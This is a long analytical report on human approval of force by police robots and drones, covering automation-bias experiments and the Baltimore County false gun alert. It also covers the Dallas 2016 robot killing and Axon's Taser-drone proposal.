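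An officer can therefore veto in time only if she is already watching. She would then need 0.6 seconds to decide, so a one-second window would be just long enough, with no room for a slow response. If the limit is set at the average response time, many vetoes will arrive late.

A longer window helps less than expected because people use some of the extra time. Earlier analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found that each additional second of warning lengthened drivers' takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If officers behaved the same way, an extra second would give them 0.7 to 0.8 seconds more to spare. Liang and colleagues add that very long warnings can reduce drivers' alertness and drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

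**Prior authorisation** adds no delay when force is used, because the person decided earlier, but the permission can become outdated. An officer who approves a shot from live video relies on an image less than a second or two old, while a commander who authorised force an hour earlier knew nothing about the man now in front of the camera. A department could reduce this risk by giving permission late and letting it expire quickly. An officer could, for example, watch a gunman on a school's cameras while the drone was in flight and authorise pepper gel against that man, in that corridor, for the next 30 seconds.

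**Approval by a senior officer** adds at least another 2.3 seconds in the table, assuming she sees the same video and responds as quickly as the first officer. If the first officer had to telephone her and describe the scene, the delay could easily exceed half a minute. Having both officers watch from the start would shorten it considerably, but the robot would still have to wait for the slower of the two. A department has time to wait for a second opinion in a siege, but in a school shooting it would do better to have a police officer with the authority to decide in the room with the pilots, where Campus Guardian Angel puts its own tactical commander instead.

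## How well an approving person catches a machine's errors

An approving officer would probably stop some of a robot's false alarms, but she might also let through many that she would have rejected on her own. In two simulations of drone strikes, participants changed their answer in 58% and 67% of the cases where a robot contradicted it, although the robot's answers were random. Those participants had nothing to check the robot's answers against. In Maryland, three people who could look at the picture rejected a false gun alert within about two minutes, but police still came and handcuffed a boy who had been holding a bag of crisps.

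### Approval as a second test

Doctors often follow up a positive screening result with a second test, and an approval step does much the same for force. In numbers of people, the result is:

wrongful uses of force = harmless people × *f* × *q*

rightful uses of force = real threats × *d* × *p*

Here *f* is again the software's false alarm rate, and *q* is the share of false alarms that the officer approves. The software detects a share *d* of real threats, and the officer approves a share *p* of the justified proposals that result.

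In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, 20 are with people who pose a real threat. The software detects 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 people. It therefore proposes force correctly 19 times and wrongly about 20 times. About half its proposals are wrong, despite the low false alarm rate, because harmless people far outnumber real threats.

| Arrangement | Rightful uses | Wrongful uses | Share of all force that is wrongful |
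| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot acts alone | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Officer approves 95% of justified proposals and 40% of false alarms | 18 | 8 | 30% |
| The same, but haste raises the 40% to 80% | 18 | 16 | 46% |

The unhurried officer spares about 12 harmless people and wrongly refuses about one justified proposal. The hurried officer spares only four.

A department has to weigh those 12 people against the harm that attackers do while the robot waits. In an extreme case, all 20 threats are gunmen who each hit one person every 10 seconds. The 2.5 seconds that approval adds would then lead to about 4.5 extra victims across the 18 attacks in which the officer approves force. Her one wrong refusal could add more than that, since a gunman who continued for another minute would hit six people. Approval would therefore avoid 12 wrongful uses of force but add about ten victims. If the robot carries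 a firearm, approval still prevents slightly more harm than it causes, but if it carries pepper gel, a department could reasonably prefer spraying 12 harmless people to letting gunmen hit ten more.

Few police encounters are like that. If only one of the 20 threats were such a gunman, the expected toll would fall to about half a victim, plus any harm the other 19 did in the meantime.

Hurrying the officer seems likely to do more harm than good on these numbers. Saving a second on each approval would reduce the number of victims by at most 1.8, even in the extreme case, and the officer would approve about eight more wrongful uses of force if haste had the assumed effect.

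### When the officer and the software misread the same image

The calculation depends heavily on *q*, which a department could easily underestimate. An officer who rarely misjudges ordinary images may often misjudge the ones the software got wrong, because darkness, distance and blur affect both the officer and the software.

Suppose a tenth of the 980 harmless people appear in poor images, and the officer judges each image herself without deferring to the software.

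| | Poor images | Clear images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless people | 98 | 882 |
| Software's false alarm rate | 11% | 1% |
| False alarms | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Officer's own error rate | 60% | 5% |
| Wrongful uses of force | 6.5 | 0.4 |

This officer would stop about two in three of the software's false alarms. Her department might expect her to stop nine in ten, because she would misjudge 10.5% of harmless people when tested on the normal mix of images. Nearly seven harmless people would suffer force, compared with two if her errors were independent of the software's.

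The chance that the software and the officer both err is the product of their error rates plus the covariance between their errors. The covariance is positive when the images that fool the software also tend to fool the officer. It could be close to zero, because software sometimes makes mistakes that a person would spot at once. A second camera angle should reduce shared errors more than a longer look at the same dark image.

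### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had as long as they liked to say which symbol it had carried.

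Participants first answered and rated their confidence, and then a robot gave its own answer. It contradicted them in half the rounds, regardless of who was right. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes, and participants didn't learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
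| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
| First answer correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the second experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted were less accurate than chance in their final answers. If a person is right 65% of the time, a random contradiction is wrong 65% of the time, so following it usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

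Still, an approval step should be compared with the robot acting alone, and a robot that answers at random is right half the time. If participants were about as accurate as usual in the rounds where the robot agreed with them, their final answers were right roughly 63% of the time in the first experiment and 53% in the second. This was more accurate than the robot alone, but less accurate than participants would have been if they had ignored it.

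Participants deferred selectively. In the first experiment, those who deferred had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This is mildly reassuring, because an officer who approves a false alarm makes the first kind of change.

Participants' confidence was less reliable after seeing the robot's answer. It rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though the agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer who feels sure after seeing a robot's proposal might likewise feel that way mostly because the software agreed with her.

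A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a plain one. When they disagreed with the machine, participants deferred to a talking humanoid 68% of the time and to a machine that displayed its answers in a text box 65% of the time. A police department therefore could not expect to prevent this deference by making its alerts look plain.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble how armies identify targets and was not particularly stressful. The results are also hard to apply to the car park because participants were relying on memory. The photograph they were looking at contained no evidence of who was there, so they were in a position closer to that of an officer who sees only a threat score.

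### Identifying aircraft under a time limit

A much larger experiment also found that people often changed their answers, though it is less useful for understanding how haste affects them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was either an algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

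Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable to the much higher rates in the drone simulations, which have a different denominator. Whether the advice was right was random, so it would have contradicted participants only about half the time. If almost nobody changed an answer that the advice supported, participants changed their answer in up to 46% of disagreements.

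The participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got every practice round right later changed 18% of their answers after advice from an algorithm, while those who got none right changed more than 25%.

Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the last five test rounds, when they had 7 seconds, than in the first five, when they had 10. Haste may have contributed, but the later pictures also hid more of the aircraft and participants may have become tired, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time. A gunman can fire in much less than 7 seconds. According to Horowitz and Kahn, earlier research suggests that time limits make automation bias more likely. The jump from 40% to 80% in the invented case is still an assumption that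 neither their experiment nor the drone simulations can confirm.

Knowing a little about artificial intelligence seems to have made people more deferential to it. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of it had a 20% chance of changing their answer after an algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. The researchers did not assign background at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

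The experiments allow a rough check on the 40% figure. Suppose the officer judging alone would misjudge a share *e* of the people behind the false alarms, and that she gives way in a share *s* of the cases where she disagrees with the software. Then

*q* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *s*

Rushed officers in the shooting game shot about 15% of unarmed men. If *e* is 15%, then *q* is 54% when *s* is 46% and 72% when *s* is 67%, both worse than the assumed 40%. Officers who can see the object clearly will probably give way less often than people who are nearly guessing, so 40% remains possible, but a department should not count on it without testing its own officers.

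### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, in separate accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the organisation's habit of defaulting to the automated settings made those failures more likely.

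In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make crucial and even obvious errors. Their three case studies cover Army and Navy air-defence incidents, and accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

The shootdowns are a serious warning about approval, but they do not provide an error rate. A wrong classification that a crew rejected would not have caused an accident, so these two cases do not show how many such errors crews caught. Patriot crews also work mainly from radar data, whereas a police officer may have video of the person.

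The role of organisational habit carries over more directly to policing. A department could create the same default without writing it down, for example by criticising officers who delay a justified use of force but never asking about the proposals that officers approve.

### The Baltimore County alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a crumpled crisp packet when Omnilert, software that searches the school system's camera images for guns, flagged him. About 20 minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

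The case did not involve a robot, and nobody was asking for approval to use force. It did involve a machine's false alarm and a rule that people must check it before calling the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which includes a statement from the county police, gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
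| 7:05–7:06 | The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official who works on school safety review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

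The reviewers reached the right answer within about two minutes of the alert, and the principal's report came 11 minutes after that. Haste at the review stage therefore does not explain what happened.

The cancellation failed because the principal did not notice it. The Banner, a local news organisation, describes the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators said that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

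The school system says it alerts other administrators only for their awareness, but any recipient with a telephone could start a police response. If 15 people receive a false alarm and each independently has a 5% chance of acting on it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A reviewer who correctly dismisses a false alarm therefore provides less protection when more people can act on it separately.

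The false alarm also became more convincing as people passed it on. The safety staff had received an image to check, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Taylor's dispatch experiment showed how dangerous such a false report can be. When the officers looked at the picture after the search, several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a gun, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. They might have approached Allen differently if they had studied the picture on the way, although a bag was easier to see once they knew he was unarmed.

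A company spokesperson blamed the software's error on the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image, but the inspector general reported that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part and asks whether the principal would have made the call if the students had been white.

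Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but it leaves out the failure to make the cancellation take effect. The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

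The wider record is more encouraging about human review. The Banner reports that the software had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Reviewers must therefore have screened out many alerts that would have sent officers to schools under an automatic system. This is probably the best evidence here that people can improve on a machine, though the number of real guns that the software or the reviewers missed cannot be determined from this figure. The reviewers also had a minute or more to decide, and an officer with two seconds might do much worse.

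### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Asking the officer for her own judgement first is not enough to stop her deferring to the robot if she can change her mind afterwards. Participants in both drone simulations answered first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

A stricter rule would let the robot fire only if the officer's first answer, given without seeing the software's, also called for force. Rushed officers in the shooting game made errors on 15% of unarmed men and 11% of armed ones. At those rates, the invented case would end with about 3 wrongful and 17 rightful uses of force, compared with 8 and 18 under ordinary approval. The real number of wrongful uses would probably be higher, because this calculation treats the officer's errors as unrelated to the software's. The officer also couldn't use the software's answer to correct her own when she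 missed a gun that it detected.

Hiding the software's answer from the officer is difficult if the robot contacts her only when it proposes force. Even from a neutral question such as "What is in his right hand?", she can infer that the software has flagged a possible weapon. The department could mix in the same question about people the software has classified as harmless, but one such question for every proposal would double the number of images she had to judge and might slow her response to a real emergency.

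Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. People planning meals have time to deliberate, so the result is more relevant to a siege than to the car park.

### Calibrated confidence

Another suggestion is to show the officer how likely the software is to be right. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the proposals marked "80%" turn out to be justified.

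A score that is accurate in testing can be badly wrong on the street. If half the people in the test images were armed, the software in the invented case would be right in 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02), or 98%, of its proposals. In the 1,000 encounters, where only 20 people pose a threat, it is right in 49% of its proposals. An officer who saw "98%" on her screen would have good reason to approve almost every proposal, even though about half would be wrong. The department would have to recalibrate the score for the kinds of calls the robot attends.

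People may also pay little attention to information about reliability. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. Participants changed their answers only about 1.7 percentage points more often for the well-tested advisers. The description had more effect on people who had done perfectly during practice, who changed 20% of their answers for a well-tested algorithm and 16% for one in training. However, the descriptions were general, and a precise score for each proposal might have more effect.

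A police robot could also withhold any proposal with a confidence score below a set level. This would resemble the US Defense Department's 2012 directive, which, Firlej and Taeihagh note, required an autonomous weapon to stop or seek further input from its operator if it could not complete an engagement as the operator intended. Withholding low-scoring proposals would reduce false alarms without using the officer's time, but it would also cause more misses and would not prevent errors that the software made with high confidence.

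### Rehearsed false alarms

Officers could practise on false alarms that the department inserted into their normal work, with the robot's weapon disabled. An officer who had seen the software mistake a phone for a gun several times would have a reason to check the next proposal. Without this practice, she might work for months before seeing an error if the software were nearly always right.

Rehearsals would also measure *q*, which departments need to know and cannot easily learn from real incidents. If an officer stopped 30 out of 50 rehearsed false alarms, her department could estimate that she would stop about 60%, give or take roughly 14 percentage points. The test images would have to include dark and blurred ones, on which the software tends to fail, or the estimate would be too high.

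The evidence that practice works is indirect. In the aircraft experiment, people with more experience of artificial intelligence relied on it more sensibly, and Kahn and colleagues recommend training along with better design and procedures. But rehearsals could lead an officer to assume that a real proposal is probably a drill. She might then reject a justified proposal, or approve a mistaken one because she thought nothing would happen.

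After the Kenwood incident, the school system added reminders about alerts to its annual scenario-based training. The inspector general found no attendance logs to confirm that principals had received the original in-person training, and recommended training twice a year. The incident is also a reason to continue drills past the reviewer's decision, to check whether everyone who saw the alert also sees the cancellation.

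### A second reviewer

Requiring two officers to approve would reduce wrongful force if they judged independently. If each approved 40% of false alarms, both would approve the same false alarm 16% of the time, and the invented case would have about 3 wrongful uses of force instead of 8. Both would approve about 90% of justified proposals, leaving 17 rightful uses.

Two officers looking at the same poor image would not make independent errors. In the earlier example with dark and clear images, one officer let through about 7 false alarms. A second officer with the same error rates would reduce that to about 4, but a department that assumed their errors were unrelated would expect between 2 and 3. A second camera might be more useful than a second officer.

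The officers could also influence each other. In the aircraft experiment, participants changed their answers most often when the adviser was a human analyst described as well trained. Even participants with perfect practice scores changed about 24% of their answers on such an analyst's advice. If the first officer says "gun" aloud, the second may simply agree, so the system should record both answers before either officer learns the other's.

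Getting the second officer's answer takes time, especially if the officers look one after the other. The department also has to decide what happens when they disagree. If either officer can authorise force, adding a second reviewer makes wrongful force more likely. In the invented case, 64% of the false alarms would get approval from at least one of two independent officers. Kenwood came close to that arrangement by accident, because after three people had rejected the alert, a fourth could still set off the police response.

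## Whether a robot has to decide in a split second

A police robot rarely has to use force within a second to protect itself, because a department can repair or replace it, but it may have to when someone is about to be hurt. Keeping the person who decides out of danger seems to reduce mistakes. In one experiment, officers shot 18% of surrendering suspects when a machine was firing plastic balls at the officers' legs, and 12% when the officers were safe. But most of the mistakes remained, and deciding from a distance may cause new ones.

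### When only the robot is at risk

An officer facing a man who may have a gun has a reason to fire early, because she may die if she waits to see what he is holding, whereas a robot that waits may be damaged. Isaacs and colleagues argue that police may be justified in using force on someone who shoots at officers, but that shooting at a robot hardly justifies it.

However, the bomb-disposal robots of two Texas police departments cost between $160,000 and $280,000 each, according to the Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas, ‘Killer Robots’* (2023). Suppose one in five men who raise a dark object at a $200,000 robot has a gun and destroys it. Waiting then costs an average of $40,000 per encounter. But few departments would publicly defend having the robot always fire first, because it would use force on four harmless men for every robot it saved.

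Officers can sometimes gain accuracy by accepting more danger. In *Sitting duck or scaredy-cat*, Nieuwenhuys, Weber and colleagues (2017) compared officers who stepped aside before firing with officers who fired first. Those who stepped first were less anxious, had more time to aim and shot more accurately. A second experiment indicated that they were also more likely to get hit, but for a robot the loss from being hit would be mostly financial.

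Waiting helps only if it brings a better view, which a robot can get by driving closer. On a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a 15-centimetre phone held by a man ten metres away is about 27 pixels long. From 2.5 metres, it is about 110 pixels long. The robot would cover those 7.5 metres in five seconds at a brisk walking pace. A zoom lens would be quicker, but it could not see round the man's body. An officer who walked that close for a better look would be taking a serious risk.

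The robot could also do something other than fire. Isaacs and colleagues report that in 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker.

Waiting still has risks. If the man shoots at the robot, he may hit someone behind it, and a machine rolling towards him may frighten him into doing something he would not otherwise do. In *Axon's Project ION*, Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) warn that armed drones could make individuals or crowds panic.

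### The reported gun in Chula Vista

The drone operator in Chula Vista recognised that a reported gun was a lighter, which corrected the error before anyone had to decide whether to use force. The officers on their way no longer expected a gun. In Taylor's simulator, expecting a gun made officers far more likely to shoot a man holding a phone.

The drones also give the operator time to look. In Chula Vista police records cited by Isaacs and colleagues, drones took an average of 3.9 minutes to respond to life-threatening calls, and ground units took 6.3 minutes. The 2.4-minute gap is about 50 times the 2.8 seconds estimated earlier for a robot to fire with approval. For less urgent calls, the averages are 6.2 minutes for drones and 10.5 for ground units. The drones and ground units may not have attended the same mix of calls, so the gap on any particular call could be smaller. The operator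 may also be unable to see the man's hands from a drone overhead.

The operators dealt with nearly a quarter of calls without sending officers. That may prevent more mistaken force than any approval screen, because no armed officer meets the person. But Isaacs and colleagues do not count how often an operator corrected a false report of a weapon. The lighter case is one of more than 16,000 calls the programme had answered by the time they wrote.

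An operator could also make matters worse. If she had mistaken the lighter for a gun, the officers would have heard the same false report twice, the second time from a colleague watching live video. An operator who can't tell what the object is should say so. A department that wants to know whether its drones help would have to record operators' wrong confirmations as well as their corrections.

### When somebody else is in danger

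The argument for waiting is that a robot can be replaced, so that argument fails when a person is at risk. The times in this table come from the experiments described earlier and are only rough guides.

| Situation | Who is at risk while the robot waits | How long it can wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man alone with the robot in an empty car park | Nobody else | As long as he stays there |
| Barricaded gunman, officers behind cover | Officers, if they have to move | Minutes or hours, until something changes |
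| Man with a knife 21 feet from a bystander | The bystander | About 1.5 seconds once he runs |
| Gunman aiming at a hostage | The hostage | Perhaps 0.4 seconds once he starts to act |
| Gunman firing into a crowd | Everyone in range | Every second may add to the harm |

In the hostage case, acting quickly may not save the hostage. If the robot waits until the gunman acts, an officer's approval will almost certainly come too late, and a robot acting alone might also be too late. If it fires earlier, the force itself could kill the hostage. A Taser, for example, makes muscles contract involuntarily, which could make the gunman pull the trigger. Police would usually gain more by using the minutes before the gunman acts to talk to him and choose a position.

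Police can also create urgency by where they stand. If officers walk beside the robot, the man with the dark object threatens them too, and the operator again has half a second to decide. A department that buys a robot to gain time would get that time only if its officers stayed behind cover. Fyfe made the same complaint about officers who rush into danger and then have no time to think.

### What fear does to shooting decisions

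*Shoot or don't shoot? Why police officers are more inclined to shoot when they're anxious* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) provides the best evidence that danger itself causes mistaken shootings. The researchers tested 36 officers with an average of 15 years of service. Life-size suspects appeared suddenly on a screen and either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered.

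The danger came from a "shoot-back cannon", an air-powered device aimed at the officers' legs. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's summary of the experiment, each officer faced 48 trials with the cannon on and 48 with it off. The cannon fired 15-millimetre plastic balls when a suspect had a gun, and hit each officer five to seven times. The table combines response times from the summary with percentages from *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*.

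| | Cannon off | Cannon on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surrendering suspects shot | 11.8% | 18.3% |
| Time to shoot an armed suspect | 0.49 s | 0.47 s |
| Shooting accuracy | 84% | 78% |

Officers made about 55% more mistaken shootings when the cannon was on than when it was off and they were safe.

Fear did not seem to change where officers looked. Twenty of them wore eye-trackers, and their gaze was much the same in both conditions. Tactical Science reports that their mistaken shots came about 0.1 seconds sooner than their correct ones, so they had probably begun to fire before they could tell whether the suspect had a gun. Many said that when the cannon was on, just seeing a suspect was often enough to make them shoot.

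The same research group found a similar effect in a later experiment, in which mistaken shootings rose from 9.7% under low threat to 16.5% under high threat. Three weeks of realistic training did not reduce the effect, according to *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*. If that holds more widely, making the decision away from the danger may prevent some mistaken shootings that training would not.

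Fear is only part of the problem, because officers still shot about one in eight surrendering people with the cannon off. The suspects appeared without warning, and officers fired at armed ones in about half a second. In Correll's shooting game, officers with slightly longer to respond made about three quarters fewer false alarms, a much larger reduction than removing fear seemed to produce in the cannon experiment. The two tests are too different to compare precisely, but they give some reason to think that time matters more than fear. A department that moved its officer to a safe desk but gave her half a second to approve force would lose much of the advantage.

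The benefit of safety could be larger or smaller than 35%. Nieuwenhuys and his co-authors acknowledge that the cannon caused only modest anxiety compared with a real armed encounter. In a more realistic scenario with an armed attacker, also covered in the review, officers' heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats a minute. But arrest-team officers in another experiment were hardly more anxious under threat, and their shooting accuracy barely changed. A department might therefore gain less from removing its robot operators from danger if it recruited them from a tactical team rather than from patrol.

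Other research suggests that anxiety affects more than the decision to shoot. *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) found that anxious officers shot an approaching suspect earlier, even though they judged the distance no differently. *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) found that more anxious officers communicated less well during arrests and used less proportionate force. In the 2017 study, these links with anxiety are correlations, and only the level of threat determined which action the officers chose.

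Removing all stress may not be ideal either. *A Reasonable Officer* cites evidence that arousal suited to the situation can improve shooting accuracy and decisions about threats, while too much or too little can impair performance. An officer who has watched a quiet screen for six hours may be safe and calm but slow to notice a man reaching into his coat.

None of this evidence directly tests remote operation. The review of eye-tracking studies does not describe any of its 15 studies as a test of remote operators. The officers with the cannon switched off were like remote operators in that they faced a screen and were in no danger. But they held a pistol, had a life-sized view, and did not have to steer a robot or wait for its video. A remote operator might also fear for a colleague or worry about being blamed for a shooting she approved.

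### What distance may make worse

A remote officer may be calmer than one on the scene but know less about what is happening. Friedman and colleagues suggest that someone on the scene may understand the situation better, negotiate under better conditions, or notice more about a suspect's demeanour. They do not measure how much a remote officer misses, but the vehicle trials described earlier give some support, since remote operators were slow to grasp the situation.

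The evidence for emotional distance comes mainly from war. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game and said it could make a person "a little bloodthirsty". They also cite scholars who argue that an operator who sees a target on a screen does not seem to be in a moral relationship with that person. The pilot's remark is one person's account and does not show that drone crews in general kill more readily than soldiers on the ground.

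It would be even harder to infer how police behave. Military crews attack enemies with missiles, often in another country. A police operator may be a few streets away, trying to make an arrest with a Taser, and may later have to justify her decision in court. She might still become detached from the people on her screen, but there do not seem to be good data on this. The participants in the drone-strike simulations described earlier were students and members of the public, so the results do not show how police or military crews would respond. It is also unclear whether people become more cautious or feel less responsible when several of them watch a robot's video and share the decision.

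There is better evidence that officers use force more often when a less lethal weapon is available. Friedman and colleagues describe a literature review that found only three studies able to say much about what Tasers cause:

- In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers. Officers used them in place of lesser force or none, and did not use firearms less. Use-of-force incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
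- In a British study, the presence of officers with Tasers went with a 23% increase in how often officers used some kind of force. The researchers did not choose at random who carried one, so more aggressive officers may have received Tasers first.
- In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of intermediate and more serious force. Nobody in the exercise was in danger.

These officers carried the Tasers themselves, so the studies cover the effect of the weapon but not of distance. A robot with a Taser would also put the officer at a distance, which could plausibly make force even easier to order.

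If removing fear cuts mistaken force by 35%, distance would have to make operators about 55% more likely to use force on harmless people to cancel the benefit. The increases in Chicago and Britain were smaller, but they included all force, justified or not. If most of the extra force in those studies fell on people who posed no threat, mistakes could have risen by a much larger percentage than total force.

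### Dallas, July 2016

The killing of Micah Johnson, the best-known case of police using a robot to kill, was not a split-second decision. This timeline draws mainly on CBS News' *A timeline of the July 7, 2016 Dallas police ambush*.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8:57 p.m. | Johnson opens fire on officers as a protest march ends |
| 9:15 p.m. | Officers corner him in a hallway at El Centro College, 30 feet from the SWAT team |
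| Next several hours | Police try to negotiate, and the two sides exchange more than 200 shots |
| Late in the siege | Police chief David Brown asks for a plan, which SWAT officers devise in 15 to 20 minutes |
| 1:28 a.m. | Police detonate an explosive on a robot a few feet from Johnson and kill him |

Johnson had killed five officers. He died about four and a half hours after his first shots and more than four hours after officers cornered him. Some accounts give shorter times. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016), also the source for the 15 to 20 minutes, describes a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation. EBSCO's *Shooting of Police Officers, Dallas (2016)* reports that police cornered him around midnight and sent the robot around 2:30 a.m. In both accounts, police still had more than two hours before they used the robot.

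Brown authorised the attack, and Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway with about a pound of C-4 explosive, according to Police1's *Timeline*. People chose Johnson as the target and decided when to kill him. In that sense, the case is teleoperation with approval from the top of the department.

It is less clear how long Brown spent on the decision. His officers spent the 15 to 20 minutes devising the plan while he briefed the public. A commander can have four hours to decide and still spend only a few minutes judging the option his staff eventually bring him.

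Police had considered several alternatives, although Brown said they "saw no other option", as The Texas Tribune (2016) reported the next morning. Police1 mentions waiting Johnson out, approaching from above and using specialised weapons, all of which police judged too dangerous. Brown also rejected a sniper shot because it would have exposed more officers, according to Dallas Observer. Police1 does not say whether the specialised weapons included tear gas, which a robot could have carried.

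Critics thought police should have waited as long as necessary, since Johnson was barricaded away from other people. Joe Pappalardo, then the editor of the Dallas Observer, replied that Johnson had claimed to have explosives, so any officer who went near him risked a blast. The claim turned out to be false, but police could not have known that. The claim was a better reason to keep officers back than to kill him, because if he had planted bombs around the city, he was the person most likely to know where they were.

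The stronger argument for acting was that he was still shooting at officers 30 feet away. Police might have reduced that danger by withdrawing and leaving a robot to watch the hallway, though they would have needed to be confident he could not get out. They were willing to lose the robot. In body-camera footage described by the Dallas Observer, a SWAT officer tells colleagues they are "welcome to blow up our robot if you need to".

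An approval step lasting a few seconds would have done no harm in Dallas. But it would not have corrected a mistaken identity, because nobody doubted that Johnson was dangerous. A second person could usefully have asked whether police still needed to kill him, which software that recognises guns cannot determine.

The attack may also have made robots less useful for waiting out a suspect. The robot's motor was audible, but the negotiator kept Johnson distracted as it approached, according to Brown's account, excerpted in InsideHook. Dallas police say they can also use robots to talk to suspects and calm a situation. But a barricaded man who remembers 2016 might reasonably shoot at any robot that approaches, even one bringing a phone so he can talk to police.

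### Axon's Taser drone

Axon's proposal for a Taser-carrying drone addresses the weapon's short range. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually need to be closer to hit reliably, so they often use a firearm against someone who is armed because it works from further away. A drone could bring the Taser close while the officers stayed back. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, argued that this would be "far safer than sending an armed human being into a volatile setting", Police Magazine reports.

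Axon asked its AI ethics board, a panel of outside advisers, about the idea in 2021. The board spent more than a year on it and designed a trial, known as Project ION, around that one use. Friedman and colleagues, former board members who wrote their assessment with the Policing Project, describe the conditions:

- A lock would stop the operator from firing until a supervisor had confirmed that the force complied with policy, for example by checking that the suspect was armed.
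- The operator could not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
- The operator would be at the scene, with a direct view of the drone and the suspect unless that was too dangerous.
- Officers would have to try to calm the situation first, unless the suspect was an imminent threat to others.

The first condition adds an approval step to teleoperation, and the second rules out prior authorisation. The third sensibly addresses the narrow camera view, but it brings somebody back towards the danger the drone was meant to avoid. The safety exception will probably apply in many of the cases where the drone would be most useful.

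In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this limited trial. The four supporters thought the safeguards were good enough, and pointed to the more than one thousand people American police had shot and killed in the previous year. The majority took the drone's potential to save lives seriously but doubted that departments would follow the rules. Officers already used Tasers on people who were handcuffed or resisted only verbally, and courts and departments often shielded them from the consequences. Some members also saw little case for the drone abroad, since police in England and Wales, for example, had killed three people in the latest year of data.

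This judgement was more about police departments than about the drone. It also applies to the supervisor's lock, because the lock does not restrain an operator whose supervisor confirms every request. The majority's argument would be weaker for a department that recorded every request and published how many its supervisors refused.

Less than three weeks after the vote, and soon after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drone to stop mass shootings, a use the board had never evaluated. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board. Nine of the twelve members resigned. Axon then paused the project, and Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product", according to Police Magazine.

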